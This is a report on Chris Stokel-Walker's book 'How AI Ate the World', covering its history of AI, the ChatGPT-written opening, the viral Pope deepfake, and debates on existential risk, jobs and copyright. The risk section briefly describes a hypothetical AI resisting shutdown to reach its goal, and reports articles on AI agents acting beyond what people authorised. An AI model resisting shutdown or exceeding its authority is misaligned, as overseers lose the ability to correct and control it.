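# Chris Stokel-Walker's "How AI Ate the World" (2024): Its Arguments and Reception

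## What is the book, and what history of AI does it tell?

*How AI Ate the World*, subtitled *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence – and Its Long Future*, is a history of artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that can do things for which people need intelligence. The British technology journalist Chris Stokel-Walker wrote it for readers without a technical background. Canbury Press published it on 9 May 2024, about seventeen months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Roughly the first third covers the history of the field up to that release. The rest is about AI's effects on work, art, politics and the environment.

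### The author and the editions

Stokel-Walker came to AI from reporting on social media. He is a freelance reporter who writes for the BBC, WIRED, the Economist, the Guardian and others. According to Tech Policy Press' contributor profile, *Chris Stokel-Walker*, he has worked as a journalist for more than a decade and teaches journalism at Newcastle University. For *YouTubers* (2019) he travelled to interview the producers and stars of online video, including KSI and the brothers Hank and John Green, according to the author's note in Bokus' *Chris Stokel-Walker*. *TikTok Boom*, published in July 2021, is about how a short-video app from the Chinese company ByteDance overtook platforms that had looked unassailable, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *TikTok Boom*. A short history of the internet followed in 2023. His background is therefore in reporting on technology companies and their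 users, rather than in computer science or the history of science.

The British paperback has 320 pages, according to Simon & Schuster's trade listing, *How AI Ate the World*. An Indian edition carries the joint imprint of Canbury and The Bombay Circle Press. Retail Maharaj's shop listing, *How AI Ate the World*, dates it to 1 December 2024 and gives it 341 pages. The Indian journalist Mohd Ujaley's review in Tech Observer, *How AI Ate The World Review*, gives 306 for the same ISBN. In 2026 the Warsaw publisher Prószyński brought out a Polish translation by Urszula Seweryńska and Mariusz Seweryński, Stokel-Walker's *How AI Ate the World* (2026). Its subtitle calls AI's future "bright" instead of long, after an ellipsis that may be ironic.

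The e-book has an introduction and thirty chapters, listed in Perlego's *How AI Ate the World*. A bookseller's page, Bookswagon's *How AI Ate the World*, groups the chapters into three parts: "Origins" (chapters 1 to 10), "Impacts" (11 to 20) and "Issues" (the rest). Bookswagon lists only twenty-nine chapters, omitting the one on copyright, so its page numbers may come from an earlier version of the text, but they still give a fair idea of the proportions. "Origins" ends on page 99 of about 300. Within it, the five chapters from the founders of the field to computer games fill 47 pages, and the three on OpenAI, the transformer and Microsoft fill 28. OpenAI dates only from 2015, so the book gives a lot of space to a few recent years.

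### From Turing to Dartmouth

The book opens with an introduction that ChatGPT partly wrote, and its first chapter is about a fake picture of Pope Francis from 2023. Stokel-Walker turns to earlier history only at the end of that chapter, starting before the Second World War and moving toward the summer of 1956, which he treats as the birth of AI. He seems to reach further back elsewhere, since the Cambridge researcher Harry Law, in an endorsement printed by the publisher, Canbury Press, describes a story that ranges "from ancient China to Victorian England".

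Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped to break the German Enigma cipher, is the book's first major figure. According to getAbstract's summary, Turing thought of the human brain as a kind of computing machine, and in the late 1940s he developed a chess program called Turochamp. Programs of this type look a few moves ahead, score each resulting position by fixed rules, such as points for having a queen or a safe king, and choose the move that leads to the best score. No computer of the time was powerful enough to run Turochamp, so Turing worked through the rules himself with pencil and paper. Ujaley writes in Tech Observer that Stokel-Walker generally portrays Turing as an outsider whose ideas were ahead of the available hardware.

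In 1950 Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, which he called the imitation game. A human judge exchanges written messages with hidden players and tries to work out which one is the machine. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Turing predicted that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a right answer after five minutes of questions. A machine that fooled the judge three times in ten would have met that prediction. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes Turing's hypothetical machine as posing as an educated English person who could write a sonnet and then discuss it with reference to Dickens's Mr Pickwick.

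The next founder is John McCarthy, an American mathematician. He and Claude Shannon, who had created information theory, discussed Turing's test in *Automata Studies*, a collection they published in 1956. Most histories date the field from a meeting that same year at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily M. Bender traces the field's name to the grant proposal that McCarthy wrote with Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester for this two-month summer project. Ujaley credits Stokel-Walker with a clear account of how McCarthy named and organised the field.

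Bender concludes from this origin that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, and that people have used the term to decide who gets resources. Even if she is only partly right, this makes a history of AI difficult to write. The approaches that shared the name after 1956 had very little method in common, and a history that treats AI as a single subject can make them look like stages of one technology.

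### Two schools, and the winters

According to Ujaley, the most important split in this part of the book is between symbolic AI and neural networks. In symbolic AI, people write explicit rules and symbols for a machine to reason with. For example, a medical diagnosis program might have hundreds of rules such as "if the patient has these two signs, consider this infection". A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and nobody writes rules for it. Training on examples sets the strengths of the connections.

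The perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, is the simplest case. It takes some inputs x₁, x₂, … (such as the brightness of points in an image), multiplies each by a weight, and outputs "yes" if the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … passes a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to move the sum toward the correct side of the threshold, then goes on to the next example. This method works for some tasks, but in 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that a single layer of such units cannot learn some very simple distinctions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but at that time nobody had a good way of training them, and funding and researchers went to symbolic AI. Rosenblatt and Minsky appear in Ujaley's list of the people in these chapters.

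An AI winter is a period when disappointment with AI reduces funding and interest. The third chapter is titled "The AI Winter Looms", and the publisher's longer description, reproduced on the bookseller IberLibro's page *How AI Ate the World*, mentions Cold War machine translation projects and government cuts. The two were linked in the United States, where the government funded research on translating Russian automatically. In 1966 an official committee found the results slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding then ended.

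The fourth chapter is called "Over to Japan". Japan's best-known part in the history of AI is the Fifth Generation project. Its government began this ten-year programme in 1982 to build computers for logical reasoning, which meant symbolic AI. Rival governments were alarmed and started funding AI again. The project fell well short of its aims, and another AI winter followed towards the end of the 1980s.

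The next two chapters, "Shall We Play a Game?" and "Ready, Steady, Go!", take their titles from games, and according to the publisher's description, the book covers the first chess programs. Games have been useful to the field because they have clear rules and an undeniable winner. They also make the contest between the two schools easy to follow. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with criteria its engineers had built in, which is Turochamp's method with vastly more computing power. AlphaGo, the program from Google's company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with neural networks. Nobody had managed to write good enough rules for judging Go positions, but AlphaGo had learned to judge them from human games and from millions of games against itself.

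### Chips, OpenAI and the transformer

From the seventh chapter on, the book covers the present boom, discussing chips, OpenAI, the transformer and Microsoft in that order. Chips come first because a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, repeated a great many times, and processors designed for video-game graphics can do many such operations at once.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Two years later, "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by eight scientists working at Google, introduced the transformer, the neural network design that made OpenAI's later products possible and on which modern language models are built. Earlier language networks mostly processed a text one word after another and tended to lose information from much earlier in the text. For each word, a transformer computes how much other words in the passage bear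 on it and mixes in information from each in that proportion. This is the "attention" of the paper's title, a word that also appears in the heading of Stokel-Walker's ninth chapter, "Attention Transforms Fortunes". The calculations for all the words in a training text can run at the same time on chips designed for parallel processing, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text.

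The result was the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A system that does this well enough can follow a question with an answer, or a request for an essay with the essay. LLMs are one kind of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 and supplied the computing power. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google, whose researchers had published the key design, had to rush out a rival, first called Bard and later Gemini. The publisher's page for the book describes Stokel-Walker meeting the people who built Bard, while later listings replace Bard with Gemini.

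Ujaley finds the narrative more urgent here than in the earlier chapters, because Stokel-Walker ties each technical step to the companies that paid for it. These companies had investors to satisfy and cloud infrastructure to fill, and competition between them turned a research programme into a commercial arms race. The book leaves out the mathematics but, in Ujaley's judgement, explains enough for readers to see why words like "perceptron" and "transformer" matter.

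### The thesis

Ujaley concludes from all this that AI began before ChatGPT and developed unevenly. It advanced, stalled, lost its funding, returned under another name and contributed to the next wave of hype, while rival schools argued over the right approach.

It is hard to dispute that today's AI has old roots. Rosenblatt was adjusting weights in response to errors more than sixty years before ChatGPT, and the training of modern language models descends distantly from that procedure. Rivalry, money and hype explain a good deal about which ideas got a hearing and when, but hardware and data mattered too. Turochamp lacked a computer to run on, though it had no serious rivals and nobody cut its budget. Much of what looks like fashion in the history of neural networks was also a wait for faster machines and more data. The cycle of boom and disappointment alone doesn't easily explain why the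 same basic idea failed to deliver in 1969 and succeeded later. The chapter on chips is the natural place for that explanation.

The pattern also doesn't mean that the present boom must end in another winter. Daniel, a reader who reviewed the book on Goodreads in April 2025, sees the same history of overselling, but he thinks the cycle began to change in the 2010s and that older books about AI are largely obsolete as a result.

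### A test case: Benjamin Franklin's presidency

Daniel also found a mistake in the book's account of the Mechanical Turk, a life-size figure at a cabinet that seemed to play chess by itself. The Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen first showed it in 1770, and a strong human player sat hidden inside. Daniel quotes Stokel-Walker as writing that the Turk beat some of the finest minds of its day, including Napoleon, the mathematician Charles Babbage, and Benjamin Franklin "two years before he became US President". Franklin was never US President. This report has the book's wording only from Daniel's quotation.

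Franklin never became US president. George Washington was the first to hold the office, in 1789, and Franklin died the following April. The "two years" probably comes from a different presidency, which Franklin took up in Pennsylvania two years after playing the Turk. Kempelen took the machine on a European tour in 1783, and at its first stop, in Paris, it beat Franklin, then the American ambassador to France, as Evan Andrews recounts in an article for History.com. Discover Magazine's *The Mechanical Turk* gives the same year for the game. Franklin sailed home in 1785, and on 18 October he became president of the Supreme Executive Council of Pennsylvania. The National Governors Association's *Gov. Benjamin Franklin* equates that post with state governor, and the list of office-holders in Archontology's *Pennsylvania* gives the same starting date.

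Franklin became "President" in 1785, exactly two years after the 1783 game, so somebody almost certainly read or noted the title and supplied the wrong country. The sentence doesn't show whether Stokel-Walker made the mistake himself or copied it from a source. Since the game did take place, this looks like a real fact that went wrong in the retelling, and it doesn't affect the book's history of AI. One sentence is also too little to estimate an error rate. It does reflect poorly on the checking, though, because an American schoolchild could have caught it, and most readers of a popular history can't so easily test claims about perceptrons or Japanese computing policy.

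## How does the book explain generative AI's rapid spread, and what are its sources?

The book's opening pages contain another historical mistake besides Franklin's presidency. ChatGPT made this one, in a passage that Stokel-Walker printed to show what the chatbot could do.

### The ChatGPT opening

Stokel-Walker (2024), in *Introduction to How AI Ate the World*, describes how he got the passage. He gave ChatGPT six bullet points that summarised the overview in his book contract, and asked for a chapter structure. The result was a reasonable but vague outline of eight chapters. He then typed "Please write chapter one", and two minutes later he had 593 words on the history of AI. They open the book unedited, and readers find out only afterwards where they came from. (In the Polish edition the count is 577, and the words are the work of two human translators, which rather spoils the trick.)

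He includes the passage to show how far AI had come in eighteen months, and because he thinks readers should know what they are dealing with. He promises that a human wrote the rest of the book. He also tried using AI for the cover. Microsoft's image generator gave him a cartoon planet devouring the world's knowledge, and he made fourteen alternatives in a quarter of an hour, but the publisher used a human designer's cover.

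ChatGPT did slightly less on its own than the four-word prompt suggests. It wrote the sentences and supplied the facts, but it already had an outline that came from Stokel-Walker's own summary, so the choice of themes was partly his.

He judges those facts "imprecise, vague and full of generalisations" but right "at a broad sweep". The best test is ChatGPT's claim that the first AI program able to understand natural language (ordinary human language rather than computer code) and reply in it came from Stanford University in the 1960s. The record points instead to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By 1961 a program called Baseball, from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could answer typed English questions about a season's baseball games. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow, a doctoral student at MIT, finished STUDENT, which turned school algebra problems into equations and solved them. Joseph Weizenbaum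 developed ELIZA, the most famous of these early programs, at MIT between 1964 and 1967. ELIZA looked for keywords in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply like a psychotherapist's, so "I am unhappy" might come back as a question about how long the person had been unhappy.

ELIZA didn't understand anything, and whether the other two did is debatable. But a stricter definition of understanding still wouldn't justify crediting Stanford, because the usual candidate is then SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. Winograd later became a professor at Stanford, which may be how the mix-up started. It may also have no particular origin, since a large language model produces likely continuations and Stanford is a likely place for an AI breakthrough.

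"Right at a broad sweep" seems generous. The Stanford sentence, the only one in the passage that credits a specific institution with a specific achievement, is wrong, and the rest is mostly too vague to be wrong. Stokel-Walker also softens one claim when he repeats it. In ChatGPT's text, a world of machines that think and learn like humans is already "a tangible reality", while he writes that we are "on the cusp" of one.

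Reviewers disagreed about whether he should have used the passage. UKTN's *The best technology books of 2024* (2024) praised the book but called the pasted text "the ultimate journalistic crime". The site's editor found the text unoriginal and disliked it as a way of explaining AI. The editor quoted a speech in which the actor Stephen Fry said that the brief period when this trick was amusing had passed. Ujaley defended the passage in Tech Observer, arguing that it makes readers face text that looks competent but has no judgement or accountability behind it. The passage surprised one Goodreads reviewer, who wrote in February 2026 that nobody would expect the twist.

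Ujaley's argument is good, but Stokel-Walker doesn't quite make it. He could have illustrated the danger by pointing out the false statement in the middle of a fluent passage, but the introduction leaves it uncorrected, so a reader who trusts his verdict will believe that Stanford was first.

### AI as a pandemic

Describing the period after ChatGPT's release, Stokel-Walker writes that AI is "mutating and spreading like a virulent pandemic" and has already fatally damaged some companies and industries. He says society has to decide whether to let AI grow unchecked and hope for the best or try to contain it, and he asks whether it is too late even to have that discussion.

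The comparison with an epidemic does explain some of this spread, because an epidemic grows when each case causes, on average, more than one new case, and some generative AI spread in much the same way. In spring 2023 BuzzFeed News reported on fans who made fake rap songs with So-Vits-SVC, a program that converts one singer's voice into another's. An American student who went by "pieawsome" trained a model of Kanye West's voice on vocals from unreleased recordings and posted it on the chat platform Discord, where other people used it and shared what they made. "YeezyBeaver", a 22-year-old from Oklahoma, began after finding a link to a voice model, with instructions, on a fan server. His first experiment went mildly viral on TikTok. Like a disease, AI can also harm people who want nothing to do with it, such as a translator who has never used a chatbot but loses clients to one.

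The word "pandemic" makes it hard to see that generative AI spread through people's decisions, because a virus has no owner and nobody wants to catch it. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and Microsoft chose to pay for much of the computing power. Users took it up because they found it useful or because an employer told them to. Managers who replace copywriters with software are also making a decision.

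Comparing AI's spread to a disease's also misrepresents how it can be contained. Governments contain a disease mostly by restricting what the public does, but with AI they can go to the company, which can change its product and sometimes does so without being told to. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested, and they went viral. Within days Midjourney had banned the word "arrested" from its prompts, BuzzFeed News reported.

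The pandemic comparison therefore fits some kinds of AI better than others. Midjourney runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can change it or switch it off. So-Vits-SVC is free software that people run on their own computers, and nobody can recall the copies. Stokel-Walker raised this problem in a January 2025 interview for Crooked Media's *Facts versus F-wits* (2025), an episode of the podcast Pod Save the UK. He argued that even with responsible companies and government regulation, the tools would already be in people's hands. This argument supports the comparison better than the one in the book's introduction does, but it applies only to software that people can run themselves.

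### The Pope in the puffer jacket

The first chapter is also about something that spread very fast, but in this story people make the decisions at every step.

Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area who kept his surname private, took up Midjourney partly to cope with his brother's early death. Stokel-Walker writes that Pablo Xavier turned a photograph of his brother into a cartoon character and sent him on heroic adventures, then moved on to funny and psychedelic pictures. On the afternoon of Friday 24 March 2023, he had taken magic mushrooms, too many by his own account. TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* quotes him as saying that it "dawned on" him to "do the Pope". At 1.48 p.m. he asked Midjourney for Pope Francis in a puffy coat by Balenciaga or Moncler, two luxury labels, walking the streets of Rome or Paris.

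Stokel-Walker uses a beach ball to explain how Midjourney handled such a request. A patch of red and white pixels could belong to a beach ball, a barber's pole or a candy cane. The software narrows this down from the surroundings, often with the help of labels that people have added, and after enough examples it can draw a beach ball on the Moon. This explains how software learns what things look like, but not how it makes a new picture. Most generators of this kind learn by removing random noise that developers have added to captioned images. To make a picture, they start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the written instruction. A system trained on many images of popes and puffer jackets can combine the two, even if no photograph has ever shown them together. Midjourney's training set held about a hundred million images, and its founder, David Holz, admitted to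 Forbes that the company had taken them from the internet without consent.

Xavier thought the results were perfect. Stokel-Walker counts three pictures, though Snopes describes a gallery of four. Xavier posted them to a Facebook group called AI Art Universe and to Reddit's forum for Midjourney users. People who saw them there knew from the forum's name that they came from AI, but the pictures themselves had no label, so copies lost that context. Stokel-Walker writes only that people took them to Twitter without it. Hyperallergic's *AI-Generated “Dope Francis” Fools the Internet* identifies one of those people as Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico, who tweeted the first picture as a joke after seeing that nobody had shared it there yet. By 25 March it had gone viral, and the model Chrissy Teigen was among those who believed it was real.

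The image of the Pope in a coat fooled people more easily than the Trump pictures had. Stokel-Walker's explanation is that an older man living in Italy with money for clothes might well own such a coat. Mike Caulfield, a misinformation researcher quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures*, points out that anyone who saw Trump under arrest could ask why no newspaper had the story, while anyone who saw the Pope could only ask whether he would wear a cool coat, which seemed possible. The hand, the glasses and the crucifix were all slightly wrong, but few people look closely at such details on a phone.

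Xavier's partner told him what was happening. He was "blown away" and frightened. Stokel-Walker forwarded him interview requests from the BBC, Time, The New York Times and others, but Xavier turned them down because he feared saying something that would make people angrier. He had grown up Catholic and felt terrible when critics of the Church used his pictures to attack its spending. His surviving brother, who is still Catholic, found the picture funny but thought it was real. Xavier posted another set, showing the Pope making gang signs, only on Instagram, where fewer people would see it, and decided to stop making pictures of public figures. Rappler wrote that the images had led to a ban from Reddit, but a Reddit spokesperson told Hyperallergic that the account's suspension had nothing to do with the post.

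### Two points from one story

Stokel-Walker writes that Xavier's story illustrates the book's two central points: that people use generative AI without thinking about the consequences, and that many begin to have doubts once they see how much they can create without meaning to. He promises to introduce hip-hop fans who make fake songs with So-Vits-SVC, and says a surprising number of them decided that AI needs limits.

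Higgins fits the first point well. He told BuzzFeed News that he hadn't intended any clever criticism and that what he made "took on a life of its own". The publisher's description, on IberLibro, goes further, claiming that "almost nobody" had thought the consequences through. The cases of two men whom journalists interviewed because their pictures had gone viral can't establish that. Most people who used Midjourney that week probably made something that nobody else noticed, so they had no great consequences to overlook.

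The 2023 reporting gives mixed support to the second point. Xavier said things would "get serious" without laws to regulate the technology, and Alpuche thought apps should label AI pictures. The rap fans in the BuzzFeed News article were less sure. To pieawsome, the songs were like fan fiction and bound to happen, for better or worse. Jered Chavez, a 19-year-old student in Florida, was uneasy about using the voices of dead artists, who can't give their approval, but he left the responsibility with the people making the music. He is also a counterexample to the first point, because he made his videos funny partly to protect himself from the controversy he expected. Higgins wasn't yet worried that bad actors would use AI images to confuse his investigations, because Midjourney's faces still looked "a bit weird".

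The book may include other fans with firmer views, and some of them may have changed their minds before Stokel-Walker wrote it. But if both of his points are right, asking users to be careful won't help much, because they will want limits only after the damage is done. Rules would have to apply to the companies or to the platforms where the pictures spread.

### The interviews behind the book

Xavier is the easiest source to confirm. Popular Science's *Why an AI image of Pope Francis in a fly jacket* reported that Stokel-Walker had tracked him down for BuzzFeed News by the Monday after he made the pictures. The chapter grew out of that interview, and Popular Science, TheWrap, Smithsonian Magazine and Rappler also took their accounts of Xavier from it. The chapter therefore contains original reporting, but much of what anyone knows about Xavier, including the mushrooms, depends on what he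 told one journalist.

Stokel-Walker had interviewed Higgins for BuzzFeed News a few days earlier, and he briefly retells that episode in the chapter. He doesn't name the promised hip-hop fans in the first chapter, but they are probably the ones from his BuzzFeed News article, since they use the same program on the same platform to imitate the same rappers.

It is less certain whether two better-known experts were sources for the book. On Pod Save the UK, Stokel-Walker mentioned talking to Sasha Luccioni, who works on AI and climate at the company Hugging Face and has tried to get figures on environmental costs from AI companies. She endorsed the book and would be an obvious source for its chapter on the environment, but nothing confirms that she was one. He also said on the podcast that he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the month before, in December 2024.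 The book had come out seven months before that interview, so it can't have drawn on it.

The publisher, Canbury Press, says that Stokel-Walker goes into Silicon Valley's laboratories and meets the insiders at Google and OpenAI who built the companies' chatbots. It says he also talks to workers who lost their jobs to chatbots and to futurologists who worry about superintelligence. The description names none of these people, which is odd because a named engineer from the ChatGPT team would help to sell the book. Ujaley's long review doesn't mention any such insider either. The meetings may well have happened, but a publisher's blurb is weak evidence for them. Justin Hendrix interviewed Stokel-Walker about the book and his reporting methods for a podcast in May 2024, but Hendrix (2024), in *AI*, published only the audio and a note that a transcript was forthcoming.

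Perlego lists endnotes and an index for the book, so a reader with a copy can trace individual claims. Bethany Dark, who reviewed it on Goodreads in January 2025, complained that much of it consists of case studies of ordinary AI users and that it engages only briefly with scholarship. The case studies work well in the first chapter, where an account of one man's afternoon shows how a joke became a deepfake that fooled people around the world. They are less useful for explaining why generative AI as a whole spread so quickly, which would require figures on who uses it and what for, and evidence from inside the companies about why they released it when they did.

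## What does the book say about risk, hype and harm?

Company motives are also central to the book's discussion of existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have warned about this risk while building the technology. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads, the book answers whether the threat is realistic or "a smokescreen to divert attention away from their growing power".

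### What Stokel-Walker thinks about extinction

No reviewer seems to have reported what the book concludes about risk, hype and harm. Ujaley comes closest, writing in Tech Observer that its closing warning is based on bias, job losses and concentrated power rather than on "science-fiction apocalypse". In her Goodreads review, Bethany Dark thought the subject was too large for Stokel-Walker to draw any concrete conclusions.

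He was blunter in the January 2025 podcast interview. According to Crooked Media's transcript, he called the idea of the Terminator becoming a reality "very much science fiction" and turned to jobs, copyright and the environment. But the Terminator is easier to dismiss than the scenario that worries most researchers who take existential risk seriously. They worry that a system, even one with no malice or robot body, could be very good at pursuing a goal its makers didn't quite intend, and would resist any attempt to switch it off because it then couldn't reach the goal.

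Some of his later reporting is closer to that worry. Scientific American's list of his articles includes two from 2026 about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, going well beyond what people had authorised or intended. The line under one headline, which an editor may have written, describes "a growing problem of control". Such incidents are a long way from extinction, but they are already happening.

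### The 5 per cent survey

The best evidence of Stokel-Walker's view at the time of the book is his early 2024 article for Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. It discusses a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. About one in seven (2,778) responded. Half of them gave a probability of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 5 per cent figure was the median, not the average as IT Brew (2024) reported, and individual answers varied widely.

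Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Stokel-Walker that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, using an often dismissive term for people who think existential risk is serious. For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine that could outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would kill everyone. He thought people were using such vague ideas as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems, a word that also appears in the book's blurb. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts had taken money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries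 to do as much good as possible with its resources and has made AI risk a priority.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it's worth knowing whether most AI researchers are concerned, though not to the exclusion of everything else. She responded to the suspicion of bias by saying that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction risk and that her colleagues' beliefs varied. She accepts the case for existential risk herself, and promoted a podcast version of her argument for it in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026).

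The objection about assumptions is correct. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that such a machine will be built, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then destroy humanity, should answer 10 per cent if told to assume the machine exists and 5 per cent otherwise. But the objection may not apply to the survey's well-known 5 per cent figure, which seems to come from a plainer question about "future AI advances", in IT Brew's wording. The low response rate could have pushed the result either way.

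Dietterich's doubt that respondents were analysing the risk carefully is harder to answer. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2060. In this one, the date was 2047. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys justifies some of the change, but an estimate that moves thirteen years in one year isn't very reliable.

The survey is therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is, though its estimate could be too low as well as too high. The line below the headline makes only the weaker claim that the survey "may have been biased". Stokel-Walker quotes four critics and only Grace in the survey's defence, which suggests he sympathised more with the critics.

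When researchers could name any worry in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest concern, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. Both surveys can be right, because someone may think extinction 5 per cent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening.

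### Is the warning a smokescreen?

People who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms usually argue that legislators and newspapers have limited time for AI, and that time spent on extinction can't be spent on discrimination or privacy. The Observer ran an essay by Malik (2024), *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, under a headline accusing tech giants of inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny.

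Warnings about AI can also help to sell it. According to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, the writer Cory Doctorow argues that AI companies' enormous valuations depend on investors believing that AI will transform the economy, and that apocalyptic warnings make the products sound powerful enough to end the world. Musk's behaviour encourages this suspicion. As GZERO Media reported, he told the British prime minister Rishi Sunak in 2023 that AI could be "the most destructive force in history", within days of his own company releasing its first model to testers.

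The timing is evidence against the theory that warnings about AI are advertising. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and when he had no chatbot to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, though someone using doom as advertising should have become gloomier. Richer companies had more power to hide, yet Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all dismissed the danger.

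In a University of Zurich study of more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, participants who had seen apocalyptic warnings about AI remained very concerned about its present harms, according to SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025). This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but it doesn't settle whether they distract governments, which have to choose what to put on a summit's agenda.

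By 2026 the companies were asking for limits on themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. He noted that earlier calls for regulation had drawn accusations of hype and "doomerism". In November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. One such limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). VandeHei and Allen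 reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the new push for reform, was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise raised the possibility that the companies only want to block new competitors.

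Sacks and the Observer headline can't both be right about the same request. A company might ask the government to put inspectors in its offices to burden its rivals, but it wouldn't do so to evade scrutiny. The 2026 proposals weaken the original smokescreen argument, but not the charge of capture. If the aim was to win over Washington, it was going badly. By October, lawmakers saw AI leaders as a growing political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

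Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) is the more careful criticism. Karpf believes that Amodei's fear is genuine, but points out that it hasn't delayed Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public and that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, whereas evaluators invited in by an AI company would either depend on industry money or earn so much less than the company's staff that they would soon apply for jobs there. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection by writing evaluators into law, but the head of a leading AI company is still drafting that law.

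If Karpf is right, Amodei can at the same time be sincere, self-interested and correct about the danger. We can't tell from his motives whether the danger is real, so it helps to listen to people who don't run a company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. According to Forbes Australia, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Stokel-Walker had interviewed him two years earlier, but on the podcast he repeated only Hinton's career advice, which was to train as a plumber.

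### Work and copyright

Ujaley reports that the book rejects predictions that AI will cause mass unemployment or free everyone from drudgery. AI changes tasks before it changes professions. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts is still a translator, but may earn less per page. The book also describes closer surveillance of workers, new kinds of outsourced digital labour, and profits that go mainly to the infrastructure's owners.

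Stokel-Walker made a similar argument in comments to Crooked Media, citing an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, mostly by changing them. He expected the effects to fall on office work in rich countries and to make it harder for young people to find jobs. A speaker in a discussion published by LSE agreed that most jobs change rather than disappear, though the presenter added that Amazon had just cut 14,000 corporate jobs, citing AI as a reason.

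The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested part of this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026). They reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. These results fit the book's claim that AI takes over tasks before professions, but that claim shouldn't reassure people looking for a first job. Employers tend to give beginners the routine tasks, so if software takes those over, a profession can survive but become harder to enter. Other causes may account for some of the gap.

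Ujaley thinks the book is at its best on the creative industries. Stokel-Walker accepts that tools change industries and doesn't romanticise every artist's objection, but he objects to the unequal power. A company can copy years of work by thousands of people and sell what it makes from it, while a single illustrator can do little about it. He found the British government evasive on the subject. He told Crooked Media that it accepted outright 47 of the 50 recommendations in its 2025 AI plan, and that two of the other three were about copyright.

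American courts have been less evasive, but they haven't settled the matter. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court held that this wasn't fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. It also distinguished the tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, so companies such as OpenAI can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to them. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, could afford a lawsuit lasting years, whereas an illustrator with a good case might not have got that far.

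### Falsehood, bias and water

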